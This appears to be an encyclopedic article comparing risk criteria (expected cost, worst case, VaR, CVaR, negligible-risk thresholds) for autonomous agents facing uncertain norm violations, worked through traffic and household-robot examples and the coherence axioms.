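# Expected cost, worst case, tail average or negligible-risk threshold: how autonomous agents should weigh uncertain norm violations

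## Norms, violation costs and uncertainty

An autonomous agent is a machine or computer program that chooses its own actions while carrying out a task, such as a self-driving car, a household robot or an AI system that runs errands online. These agents operate among people, under laws, local customs and moral prohibitions, and they often cannot know beforehand whether an action will break one of these rules, or how badly. A car that pulls out around a parked lorry will probably do no worse than touch a solid line, but it could hit a motorcyclist. The agent therefore needs a method for ranking its actions by the violations they might cause. The main candidates are to compare the average cost, the worst possible cost or the average cost over the worst share of outcomes, or to ignore risks below a cut-off. These methods can rank the same two actions in opposite orders.

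### What a norm is for a machine

A norm is a rule about what an agent must or must not do. Unlike a physical limit, it can be broken. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives the example of a red light, which forbids a car to go on but does not physically stop it as a concrete barrier would. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the same distinction into a test environment for AI agents, where norms classify behaviour as permissible or impermissible. Agents can still make forbidden moves, but they receive a visible sanction when they do.

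A designer can sometimes avoid having to weigh uncertain breaches by making them impossible. The research agenda *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) calls this regimentation, and uses enforcement to mean detecting breaches and punishing them. An example of regimentation is a lock that will not open for a cleaning robot at night. Regimentation works where the designer controls the surroundings, which nobody does on a public road, and it does not help when two norms conflict.

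Norms often conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, define a conflict as a situation in which two things are both obligatory but cannot both happen. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) opens with the example of a highway where the limit is 65 mph but most people drive at 80. A car can obey the limit or keep up with traffic, and either choice may raise the risk of an accident. Formal logics of obligation handle such conflicts badly. In the standard ones, a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory, which gives the agent no guidance. The agent needs a way to tell which violation would be less bad.

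### Putting a number on a breach

The violation cost of a breach is a number that reflects the importance of the norm and the severity or duration of the breach. The crudest scoring assigns the same number every time, as NormGym does with a fixed penalty for each sanctioned step. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, a paper from the self-driving car company nuTonomy, show how much information this loses. They score violations of a 45 km/h speed limit in three ways: yes or no, by the time spent above the limit, and by that time multiplied by the largest excess speed. The choice of score can reverse which of two breaches is worse, even before probability is considered. Suppose one car drives at 50 km/h for ten seconds and another at 90 km/h for five. The yes-or-no score rates them equally, duration makes the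 slower car twice as bad (10 against 5), and duration times excess speed makes the faster car more than four times as bad (225 against 50).

For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues propose measuring the violation cost by the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Braking then lowers the cost even after a collision becomes unavoidable, whereas a yes-or-no score would stay the same.

Another option is to assign graded penalty points. In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) give a speeding car 1 point for less than 10 mph over the limit, 2 points for 10 to 19 mph and 3 points for 20 mph or more. Rolling past a stop sign adds 2 points. Penalties are applied at every time step and summed over the plan. In one example, a car reaches its destination in 30 units of time but incurs 15 points by entering a no-entry street and speeding on all four legs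 of the route. The fully lawful plan takes 67 units and incurs no points. The scale is illustrative, and they expect specialists in ethics and traffic regulation to set the real one.

The simplest way to represent a norm's importance is as a weight. Kasenberg and Scheutz define a norm as a rule paired with a positive number, which is added to the total for each time step in which the agent suspends the rule. Later steps count slightly less, which keeps the sum finite over an endless future. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this discounting debatable because it treats a violation as less serious merely because it happens later.

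### Weights and strict priority

Weights put all norms on one scale, so enough small violations add up to a large one. Kasenberg and Scheutz test their method on a vacuum-cleaning robot, giving clean rooms a weight of 1 and human safety a weight of 40,000. Before discounting, 40,000 steps of dirty floor are therefore as bad as one step of injury.

Some people reject any such rate of exchange. Kant and several later philosophers held that certain prohibitions are absolute, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recounts. The formal counterpart is strict priority, an ordering in which no amount of compliance with a lower norm can make up for any loss on a higher one. It is also called lexical or lexicographic priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first.

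The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues can express this. A rulebook is a set of rules, each with its own violation score, arranged by priority. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop must either stay in its lane and collide or swerve across a double solid line. If the collision rule ranks highest, the car swerves, however badly it breaks the rule about the line. If every rule has a different rank, the rulebook is a lexicographic order. Wongpiromsarn, who extends rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, points out that two rules may also be incomparable, as the safety of property and the safety of animals may be, or have equal rank, in which case a weighted sum can combine their scores.

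On Tummala and Inclezan's three-point scale, failing to stop for pedestrians carried the same penalty as entering a no-entry street. They suggest raising the penalty for failing to stop to 50 points, but on weights alone, seventeen 3-point offences would still outweigh it. So they add a constraint that excludes any plan with such a penalty. This removes the trade-off, but leaves the agent with no plan when every available plan harms someone. For those cases, they replace the constraint with a strict priority rule: minimise harm to people first, then consider time and other penalties. Censi and colleagues avoid this problem because their formalism treats no outcome as infeasible, so when all outcomes are terrible, the agent chooses the least terrible.

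### One policy, many possible costs

The scores so far apply to breaches that have already happened, but an agent has to choose beforehand. The usual mathematical model for such choices is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states and certain actions available in each. A state describes everything relevant, such as a robot's position, its battery charge and who is in the room. For each state and action, transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Most versions also attach a reward to each step, and a model of norm-following can attach a violation cost.

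A policy specifies what the agent does in every state it may reach. It has to cover all of them because the agent chooses only its actions, and the state that follows is random.

A delivery robot parks its trolley in front of a fire door while it waits for a lift. Blocking the door breaks a norm, at a cost of 2 for each minute begun. The lift comes in any given minute with probability 0.8, and the robot's policy is to wait until it does. The total cost is then 2 with probability 0.8, 4 with probability 0.16, 6 with probability 0.032 and 8 with probability 0.0064. In the remaining 0.16 per cent of cases it is 10 or more, with no upper limit. The robot follows the same policy in every case, so the policy's violation cost is a probability distribution (a list of possible totals and the chance of each) rather than a single number. Comparing two policies therefore means comparing two distributions.

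### Three sources of uncertainty

The simplest kind of uncertainty is about what an action will cause. Someone who drives a friend to the airport knows that killing a pedestrian is forbidden, but still runs a small risk of killing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that banning every action with some chance of a serious violation would be excessive, since plausibly every action carries such a chance.

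An agent may also be unsure whether a norm applies in its situation. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, describe a self-driving car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. One norm, of weight 1, requires the car to move to the right. Another, of weight 2, forbids moving right if a cyclist is there. Moving right has a violation cost of 0 if the road is clear and 2 if there is a cyclist, while staying put has a cost of 1 in either case. The best action therefore depends on whether a cyclist is there, which the car cannot tell.

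Engesser and Ciabattoni show that the gap between facts and beliefs closes if the designer rewrites the norms in terms of the agent's own beliefs ("do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist") and those beliefs are accurate. However, this wording also fixes how much a slight possibility counts, and does so at the cautious extreme, by forbidding the move whenever a cyclist is conceivable. Norms can also be defeated, or lose their force, while the agent is acting, sometimes because of the agent's own actions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) adds separate signals to a Markov decision process for compliance with a norm, for the norm's defeat and for the agent's responsibility for that defeat.

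This second kind of doubt, about which norms apply, is greatest when nobody has told the agent the local rules. In NormGym, an AI model enters a simulated community, such as a café, with a hidden, arbitrary rule, and has 200 steps to work it out from what others do and which moves are punished. The best model, Claude Opus 5, then finished its task without a breach in 55.3 per cent of test episodes on the familiar floor plan. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0 per cent, and 90.7 per cent once the experimenters told it the rule, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. In one run it kept believing a false rule about staying away from members of another group, despite 173 unpunished moves that contradicted it. Invented rules are harder to guess than traffic law, and NormGym does not test how well these models apply norms they met in training. But an agent in an unfamiliar workplace or household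 may well face rules that nobody has written down.

The third source of uncertainty is how other people react to the agent. Wongpiromsarn considers a car travelling at 15 metres per second with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 0.1 per cent chance that one of them steps into the road whatever the car does. If the car slows gently, someone may take this as an invitation to cross, and the chance rises to 1 per cent. Wongpiromsarn measures the violation by the square of the speed at impact. Holding speed then gives a violation cost of 225 with probability 0.001, and slowing gives 175 with probability 0.01; the cost is otherwise zero in both cases. The figures are invented, but the structure is fairly common. The apparently careful action makes a collision milder but ten times as likely, and an agent that ignored the pedestrians' reactions would account only for the first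 effect.

### The choice that norms leave open

Suppose the agent knows the norms, the cost of violating each, and the full distribution of costs for each action. It must decide whether to take an action that is almost sure to cause a small breach or one that will almost certainly cause none but has a very small chance of causing a grave one. For example, a car passing a parked lorry could cross a solid line to give it a wide berth, or squeeze past inside the lane and risk hitting someone who steps out from behind it.

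If one action's violation cost is no higher than another's in every possible circumstance, the first action should not rank as riskier. This is the only condition that Wongpiromsarn imposes on risk measures in general. It does not settle whether to cross the line, because crossing is slightly worse in nearly all circumstances and far better in a few.

The weights also don't determine how an agent should treat uncertain violations. If a grave breach has a weight of 1,000 and a small one a weight of 1, a certain grave breach is as bad as a thousand certain small ones, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of the grave breach need not be exactly as bad as one certain small breach. An agent could accept these weights and still give up more than the expected loss to avoid the risk, just as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss. Strict priority leaves a similar question open.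 It ranks the pedestrian's life above the solid line, but doesn't settle whether a remote chance of a death already counts as a loss on the higher norm.

An agent should weigh how serious an error would be as well as how likely it is. The philosopher Frank Jackson illustrates this with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses at length. A doctor is treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without fully curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. She ought to prescribe A, even though she is certain it is not the best drug, so an agent should not always choose the action most likely to be right. The case does not show how much weight the seriousness of an error should get, because almost any sensible method picks A when the chance of death is even. The choice is harder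 when that chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

Choosing an action also requires a risk criterion, a rule that turns the distribution of violation costs for each action into one number, or a verdict. Engesser and Ciabattoni need one even for their cyclist example. They use the highest cost compatible with the car's beliefs, because they consider it unrealistic to assume the best and unjustified to average when the possibilities may not be equally likely. Their car therefore stays where it is. A car with the same norms and weights that had a probability for the cyclist and used the average cost would move over whenever that probability was below one half.

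## Formal comparison of the four criteria

The criteria disagree much more about the parked lorry than about the cyclist. If we assign numbers to the choice between crossing the line and squeezing past, we can work it out by hand and see most of the differences between the criteria.

In option L, the car steers wide and crosses the solid line unless the lorry leaves just enough room. The violation cost is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. In option R, the car squeezes past inside the lane. This breaks no norm unless someone steps out from behind the lorry, which has probability p and a violation cost of 1,000. The car should presumably squeeze past if p is tiny and steer wide if p is large. The criterion determines the switch point, which is the probability of the severe violation at which an agent stops accepting that risk and takes the minor violation instead.

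### Expected cost and worst case

The expected cost of an action is the sum of its possible violation costs, each multiplied by its probability. For L this is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and for R it is 1,000p. The two are equal at p = 0.0009, so an agent that minimises expected cost chooses R and squeezes past if the chance of hitting someone is lower than that.

The worst case is the highest violation cost that has any chance of occurring. L scores 1, and R scores 1,000 for every p above zero, so the switch point is 0 and even a one-in-a-billion chance makes the car cross the line.

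Majumdar and Pavone's *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) describes expected cost and worst case as the two criteria that roboticists use most, but finds neither satisfactory as a general rule. Knowing that a car does not crash on average would do little to reassure a passenger, and a car designed to rule out every crash could never be driven. The paper accepts expected cost where the distribution of costs has no long tail, and worst case for low-level tasks such as tracking a planned path.

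### Value-at-risk and chance constraints

Value-at-risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest cost d for which the probability of a cost of d or less is at least α. At α = 0.95, the VaR of L is 1, because L costs 0 with a probability of only 0.1. R costs 0 with probability 1 − p, so its VaR is 0 until p passes 0.05 and 1,000 after that. The switch from R to L therefore comes when the probability of running someone over passes 0.05.

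Few designers would choose that rule knowingly, but many use it under another name. A chance constraint requires the probability of a violation to stay below a stated limit, and Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that this is the same thing as a limit on VaR:

P(cost > c) ≤ 1 − α if and only if VaR at level α ≤ c.

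If the cost is at most c with probability at least α, then VaR is at most c, because VaR is the smallest value with this property. Conversely, if VaR is at most c, then the cost is at most c whenever it is at most VaR. By definition, the cost is at most VaR with probability at least α, so it is also at most c with probability at least α.

With c = 0 and α = 0.95, the constraint allows at most a 5 per cent chance of any violation. It excludes L and admits R even at p = 0.04. With c = 1, only breaches more serious than crossing the line count, so both options pass and the agent must choose between them on other grounds, such as travel time. A sensible designer would set the limit for collisions far below 5 per cent, but however strict the limit, the constraint does not measure how bad a collision would be. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events but not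 where the cost can vary widely.

One counterexample to minimising VaR compares two controllers. The first costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At level 0.7, the first has a VaR of 2 and the second a VaR of 1.99, so a robot that minimises VaR picks the second.

### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. The measure comes from finance, where the usual levels are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Some papers, including Majumdar and Pavone's, instead use α for the size of the tail, so their α = 0.05 corresponds to α = 0.95 here.

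At level 0.95, the worst twentieth of L's outcomes all cost 1, so L scores 1. As long as p is below 0.05, R's worst twentieth consists of every accident plus some harmless passes, so R scores 1,000p / 0.05 = 20,000p. The scores are equal at p = 0.00005, so the highest accident probability the CVaR agent accepts is one-eighteenth of the highest the expected-cost agent accepts.

Filling up the tail with harmless passes matters because violation costs are usually zero with an occasional jump, and the common description of CVaR as the average of the costs beyond VaR is wrong for such distributions. R's VaR is 0, and the average of its costs above 0 is 1,000 however small p is, which is the worst case. Averaging the costs at or above 0 includes every outcome and gives the expected cost. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) resolves this by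 splitting the probability at VaR and counting only as much of it as is needed to fill the tail. For R at p = 0.00005, the tail then consists of 0.005 percentage points of accidents and 4.995 points of uneventful driving, and its average cost is exactly 1.

The same two mathematicians had earlier found a formula that does the splitting automatically. As Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed for smooth distributions, and later for all distributions,

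CVaR at level α = the minimum over b of b + E[max(cost − b, 0)] / (1 − α),

where E stands for the average. The number b works like a reserve. The agent sets b aside for certain and pays for any overshoot at a marked-up rate, which is twentyfold at level 0.95. For L, a reserve of 0 gives 0.9 × 20 = 18, and a reserve of 1 gives 1 with nothing left to overshoot, so the minimum is 1. For R at p = 0.0001, a reserve of 0 gives 0.1 × 20 = 2 and a reserve of 1,000 gives 1,000, so the minimum is 2. The cheapest reserve is always VaR, or a range of values starting at VaR.

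With this formula, a planning algorithm can search for the best action and the best b together, without computing VaR first. If the cost is a convex function of the decision (roughly, bowl-shaped), CVaR is convex too, so the search cannot get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest overall. A search that minimizes VaR can get stuck this way, because VaR may not be convex even when the cost is.

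CVaR is never lower than VaR at the same level, so a limit on CVaR also enforces the matching chance constraint. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) sets out this relation for robot controllers. Meeting the chance constraint does not guarantee that the CVaR limit is met. For example, at p = 0.04, R has a VaR of 0 but a CVaR of 800.

### Dropping improbable outcomes

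The threshold rule starts from a small probability ε, deletes every outcome less likely than ε, and averages what remains. Let ε be 0.001. Nothing drops out of L, which scores 0.9. R scores 0 while p is below 0.001. From 0.001 upwards the accident counts in full and R scores 1,000p, which is at least 1. The switch point is 0.001. (Some versions rescale the surviving probabilities so that they add up to one, which changes nothing in this example.)

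At a severity of 1,000, this rule is hardly different from expected cost, since the two disagree only for p between 0.0009 and 0.001. They disagree more when the accident is worse. Suppose that the person who steps out is leading a school party, and the violation cost is 1,000,000.

| Criterion | Score of L | Score of R (severity 1,000) | Switch point, severity 1,000 | Switch point, severity 1,000,000 |
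|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | 1,000 for any p above 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, level 0.95 | 1 | 20,000p, for p up to 0.05 | 0.00005 | 0.00000005 |
| Expected cost | 0.9 | 1,000p | 0.0009 | 0.0000009 |
| Threshold, ε = 0.001 | 0.9 | 0 below p = 0.001, then 1,000p | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| VaR, level 0.95 | 1 | 0 up to p = 0.05, then 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

When the severity rises a thousandfold, the switch points for CVaR and expected cost fall by the same factor, but the threshold rule's switch point stays the same. At p = 0.0009, the more severe version of R has an expected cost of 900, a thousand times that of L, and the threshold agent still chooses R.

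In general, the threshold agent switches at ε or at 0.9 divided by the severity, whichever is larger. In this example, it behaves like an expected-cost agent below a severity of 900, and above 900 its switch point stays at ε however severe the accident becomes. The worst-case criterion does respond to severity when it compares two grave risks, but its switch point stays at 0 here because the severity of 1,000 exceeds 1.

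### What each criterion leaves out

Any rule that reduces a distribution to one number loses information. Expected cost ignores the spread, so it gives the same score to a guaranteed cost of 1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a cost of 1,000.

The worst-case criterion ignores probabilities, which makes agents excessively cautious. It also makes planning by simulation unreliable, because a single freakish or noisy simulation can determine an action's score. Averaging over all the simulations has the opposite fault, since many harmless futures dilute a few dangerous ones. *RCSP* (2026), a method for steering robots among moving obstacles, addresses both problems by scoring each possible command on the average of the riskiest share of its simulated futures, which is CVaR.

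VaR ignores everything beyond its cut-off. Sarykalin and colleagues consider this an advantage in some settings, because nobody can estimate the far tail well and a measure that ignores it is more stable. They add that a trader may prefer VaR, since the firm bears the extreme losses and the trader can find another job, while the firm's owner will probably prefer CVaR. When an autonomous agent causes extreme losses, they fall largely on bystanders, who have the same reason as the owner to prefer CVaR but no say in which measure the agent uses.

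CVaR discards everything outside the tail. At level 0.95, L scores 1 whether the chance of crossing the line is 5 per cent, 90 per cent or 100 per cent, because the worst twentieth of outcomes are all crossings. An agent guided by CVaR alone therefore has no reason to prefer a route with a 5 per cent chance of the minor breach to one with a 90 per cent chance. Sarykalin and colleagues recommend a mixture of CVaRs at several levels, which gives some weight to the rest of the distribution.

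CVaR also depends heavily on the part of the distribution that is hardest to estimate. Suppose the true p is 0.00005, so that R's CVaR is exactly 1, and engineers estimate it from 1,000 recorded passes. About 95 per cent of such samples contain no accident and give an estimate of 0. A sample with one accident gives 20. Expected cost has the same problem, since these samples give estimates of 0 and 1 when the true value is 0.05. But CVaR does worse than VaR in the simulations of Yamai and Yoshiba, which Sarykalin and colleagues review. The simulations drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 losses each. Errors in CVaR were clearly larger than errors in VaR for portfolios with fat tails, and similar for those close to a bell curve. Sarykalin and colleagues note that the comparison is not entirely fair, because CVaR measures a deeper part of the tail than VaR does at the same level. In one credit-risk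 case, CVaR at 0.95 equalled VaR at 0.99. They still advise against relying on CVaR without a good model of the tail.

The threshold rule considers each outcome separately, discards those that are too improbable, however severe, and keeps the rest. Unlike VaR, it distinguishes a 4 per cent chance of a scrape from a 4 per cent chance of a death.

### From the average to the worst case

CVaR is a family of criteria, one for each level. At level 0, the "tail" is the whole distribution and CVaR equals expected cost. As the level rises, the average covers a smaller and worse share of outcomes. The table uses the lorry example, with R's score calculated for p = 0.0001.

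| Level α | CVaR of L | CVaR of R at p = 0.0001 | Switch point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 0.00005 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 0.00001 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 100 | 0.000001 |
| 0.9999 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.0000001 |

R's score equals its worst case of 1,000 whenever the tail is no larger than the probability of the accident. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove the general result for distributions with finitely many outcomes. They also prove that CVaR changes continuously with the level. By contrast, when p = 0.0001, R's VaR jumps from 0 at levels up to 0.9999 to 1,000 at every higher level, so a change in the fourth decimal place of the level can reverse the decision.

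A designer can choose any switch point between 0.0009 and 0 by choosing α. But there is no mathematical basis for preferring one α over another, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.999 lowers the switch point by a factor of 100. For any α below 1, the switch point stays above zero, so a remote enough risk of a grave breach does not outweigh the minor one.

### Axioms for measuring risk

One way to choose among criteria is to list properties that any reasonable measure of risk should have and discard the measures that lack them. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, did this for financial risk, and call a measure coherent if it has four properties. Write ρ(X) for the score of an uncertain cost X:

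- **Monotonicity:** if X is no higher than Y in every circumstance, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- **Translation invariance:** adding a certain cost c to X raises the score by exactly c.
- **Positive homogeneity:** multiplying every cost by the same non-negative number multiplies the score by that number.
- **Subadditivity:** ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y), so that the score for two risks together never exceeds the sum of their separate scores.

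Expected cost, worst case and CVaR are all coherent. VaR is not, because it lacks subadditivity, which means that the VaR of two risks together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose a household robot has two errands, each with an independent 4 per cent chance of a breach that causes a loss of 100. At level 0.95, each errand has a VaR of 0, because the chance of no breach is 96 per cent. The chance of no breach on either errand is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 per cent, which is below 95 per cent, so the pair has a VaR of 100. CVaR at the same level is 80 for each errand and 103.2 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160.

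Expected shortfall is another name for CVaR. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* describes a similar case of two bonds that never default together. Each bond has a VaR of 8.9, but a portfolio of both has a VaR of 27.8.

An agent under a chance constraint can pass the test on each errand and yet may have a high probability of at least one breach over the whole day. The designer can instead set a single limit on the probability of any breach across all errands. Sarykalin and colleagues raise this choice between separate and joint limits, and add that there is little guidance on where to set either.

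The threshold rule fails subadditivity in the same way. Suppose two errands each have a 0.0006 chance of a breach with a cost of 1,000. When ε is 0.001, each errand scores 0. If the breaches never coincide, the pair has a 0.0012 chance of that cost and scores 1.2.

The negligible-risk threshold can even fail monotonicity, because making a plan worse in one respect and better in none can lower its risk score. For example, a plan might cost 1,000 in either of two circumstances, each with probability 0.0006. The cost of 1,000 then has a total probability of 0.0012, which meets the threshold, and it contributes 1.2 to the score. If one circumstance becomes slightly worse and costs 1,001, the two costs are counted separately, each with probability 0.0006. Both now fall below the threshold, so the score drops to 0, as if the plan carried no risk.

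A designer can fix this by applying the probability threshold to a fixed list of circumstances instead of to costs. The score then depends on how finely the list divides those circumstances. "Someone steps out" may be likely enough to count even if "a child steps out" and "an adult steps out" would each fall below the threshold when listed separately. Whether an agent should ignore small probabilities at all is a separate, largely philosophical dispute.

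Monotonicity seems an obvious requirement, but a popular criterion in robotics violates it. Some planners minimise the average cost plus a multiple of the variance. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers across four equally likely circumstances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second controller's cost is never lower and is higher in one circumstance. But with a multiple of one, the first scores 3.75 and the second 3.4375, so the robot chooses the second because its costs vary less.

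### The case for the axioms in robotics

Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should meet all four of Artzner and colleagues' conditions and two more. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to leave a deposit to cover whatever the robot may do, and they interpret ρ as the size of that deposit. Monotonicity means that a car that incurs lower costs than another in all weather should not need a larger deposit. A fee of 50 that is certain to be charged should add 50 to the deposit. Subadditivity means that two robots together should not need a larger deposit than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may make up for the failure of the other.

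This discount has no basis when two costs always rise and fall together, so one of the two extra conditions, comonotone additivity, requires the score of their total to equal the sum of their scores. The other, law invariance, requires two uncertain costs with the same distribution to have the same score.

Expected cost, worst case and CVaR meet all six conditions, and VaR meets all except subadditivity. A theorem from mathematical finance shows that a criterion meets all six exactly when it is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. For example, putting half the weight on level 0 and half on level 0.95 gives L a score of 0.95 and R a score of 10,500p, so the switch point is about 0.00009.

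In the lorry example, R's CVaR at p = 0.0009 is at least as high as L's at every level, so every weighted average of CVaRs must have switched to L by that probability. The axioms therefore confine the switch point to between 0 and 0.0009. This excludes the threshold rule at 0.001 and VaR at 0.05, but leaves open whether the car should tolerate nine chances in ten thousand or none at all.

A second theorem shows that every coherent criterion is equivalent to taking the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at level 0.95, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the agent's estimated probability of any outcome by at most twenty. A CVaR agent therefore chooses like an expected-cost agent that allows for its probabilities being up to twenty times too low. This is arguably a better reason than the analogy with deposits to use CVaR in systems that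 estimate rare events poorly. However, CVaR gives no protection against an accident to which the model assigns zero probability.

Majumdar and Pavone hoped that roboticists would follow the example of banking, where the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines for market risk in 2014. They describe no comparable change by a robot regulator, but researchers have begun to use these kinds of measures. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) lists limits on VaR and CVaR among the alternatives to limiting the average total cost when an agent learns by trial and error. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (2026) builds on the class of measures that Majumdar and Pavone recommend, also called spectral risk measures.

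### Do axioms from finance fit norms?

The deposit argument assumes that all costs are in money, as Majumdar and Pavone state explicitly, but violation costs are not. The difference may be harmless if every norm has a weight on one scale, since the weights supply a common unit. Strict priority rules out a common unit, so there is no total cost to which the axioms could apply, and they can apply only to each norm separately. Wongpiromsarn does this by giving every rule in a rulebook its own risk measure, and even VaR is admissible there because it is monotone.

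Subadditivity loses much of its original motivation as well. One investment can offset the losses of another, but a delivery robot that keeps clear of a fire door does not offset the harm done by a second robot that blocks one. Majumdar and Pavone leave open whether to drop both conditions on combined risks for low-level control. Their example is a humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target. It cannot do either task separately, so it is unclear what the sum of the two separate risks would mean. For norms, there is still good reason to keep subadditivity, because without it an operator can make a risk disappear from the assessment by dividing a job into small enough pieces, as with the two errands.

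Positive homogeneity is more doubtful. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (2022), a literature review, reports that some authors find it too restrictive even in finance and use convex risk measures, a broader class that doesn't require it. The condition is unobjectionable if multiplying all costs by a thousand only changes the units. But it also prevents an agent from becoming more cautious as the stakes rise from scratched paint to lost lives, unless the designer builds that caution into the costs.

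A law-invariant criterion depends only on the distribution of total violation cost, so it does not account for who bears the risk. Suppose one delivery route exposes the same neighbour to danger every day and another spreads an equal danger over a hundred people. If the total violation costs have the same distribution, the two routes must receive the same score, even though many people would call the first unfair.

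*Reference-Dependent Utility Optimization for Goal-Oriented Communication Systems* (2026) distinguishes axioms for assessing the risk of a loss from axioms for ranking uncertain prospects by preference. Coherence belongs to the first kind. A coherent measure may therefore be excellent for deciding how much money to hold against a robot's accidents, but may not be right for choosing the robot's actions. An agent can combine the two approaches, for example by ranking actions by preference and using CVaR to limit which actions are eligible.

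A defender of expected cost can also deny that a special criterion is needed. If the car should switch at p = 0.00005, its designer can raise the cost of hitting someone from 1,000 to 18,000 and keep averaging. Majumdar and Pavone call such adjustments "cost function hacking" and warn that careless ones lead to irrational behaviour. The adjustment works in the lorry example, but it also changes choices that involve no uncertainty. A certain collision now counts as much as 18,000 certain line crossings, whereas under CVaR it still counts as 1,000. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on whether the extra caution reflects how bad the collision is or how the agent should treat a chance of it.

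All six conditions concern a single assessment. An agent that acts over many steps must reassess as it goes, and if it applies CVaR to the final cost, it can initially reject a plan that it would accept in every situation it could reach one step later.

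## Formal results for decisions made over time

An agent that minimises expected cost never reverses itself in this way, because averages add up. The expected total of a task is the sum of the expected costs of its steps, even when one step affects the next. The agent can therefore plan backwards. It finds the best action for every state it could be in at the last step and records the expected cost. It then moves one step earlier, where an action's score is its immediate cost plus the average of the recorded values of the states it may lead to. Bellman's equation expresses this rule:

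V(s, t) = the minimum over actions a of c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′, t + 1)

Here V(s, t) is the lowest expected cost from state s at step t to the end of the task, c is the immediate cost, P is the transition probability, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Costs already incurred add the same amount to every option, so they cannot affect the choice. To minimize the worst case, the agent can use the same calculation but replace the average with the highest V among the possible next states.

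The CVaR of a total cost is not generally the sum of the CVaRs of the individual steps. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) attributes the difficulty with risk criteria to the fact that they do not add up over steps and depend on more than the current state. For example, whether a total cost of 3 falls in the worst tenth of outcomes depends on how every other course of events would have ended, including those that can no longer happen.

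### CVaR of the total and CVaR at every step

Suppose a cleaning robot passes ten doorways on its round. At each one, independently of the others, it has a 0.1 chance of getting in someone's way, at a violation cost of 1. The expected total cost is 1. The robot commits no violation in 34.9 per cent of rounds, one in 38.7 per cent, two in 19.4 per cent and three or more in 7.0 per cent. The worst 10 per cent of rounds therefore consists of the 7.0 per cent with three or more violations and another 3.0 per cent with two. The average cost of these rounds is about 2.85, which is the CVaR of the total cost at level 0.9, called static CVaR.

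A designer can restore backward calculation by replacing the average in Bellman's equation with CVaR. The result is called nested or iterated CVaR. At the tenth doorway, the worst tenth of outcomes are all violations, so the score is 1. At the ninth, the robot adds this 1 to the immediate cost, which is also 1 in the worst tenth of outcomes, so the score is 2. By the first doorway the score is 10, which equals the worst case, a violation at every doorway, even though that has a probability of one in ten billion.

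| Chance per doorway | Expected total | CVaR of the total, level 0.9 | CVaR at every step, level 0.9 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.85 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 4.40 | 10 | 10 |

A fairly mild risk criterion can produce extreme caution when it is applied step by step. Suppose a robot's round passes through ten doorways, with a 0.1 chance of a violation at each, and its designer has chosen nested CVaR, which takes the average of the worst tenth of outcomes at every step. The robot then chooses a detour that is certain to cause nine violations over the round, which causes one on average.

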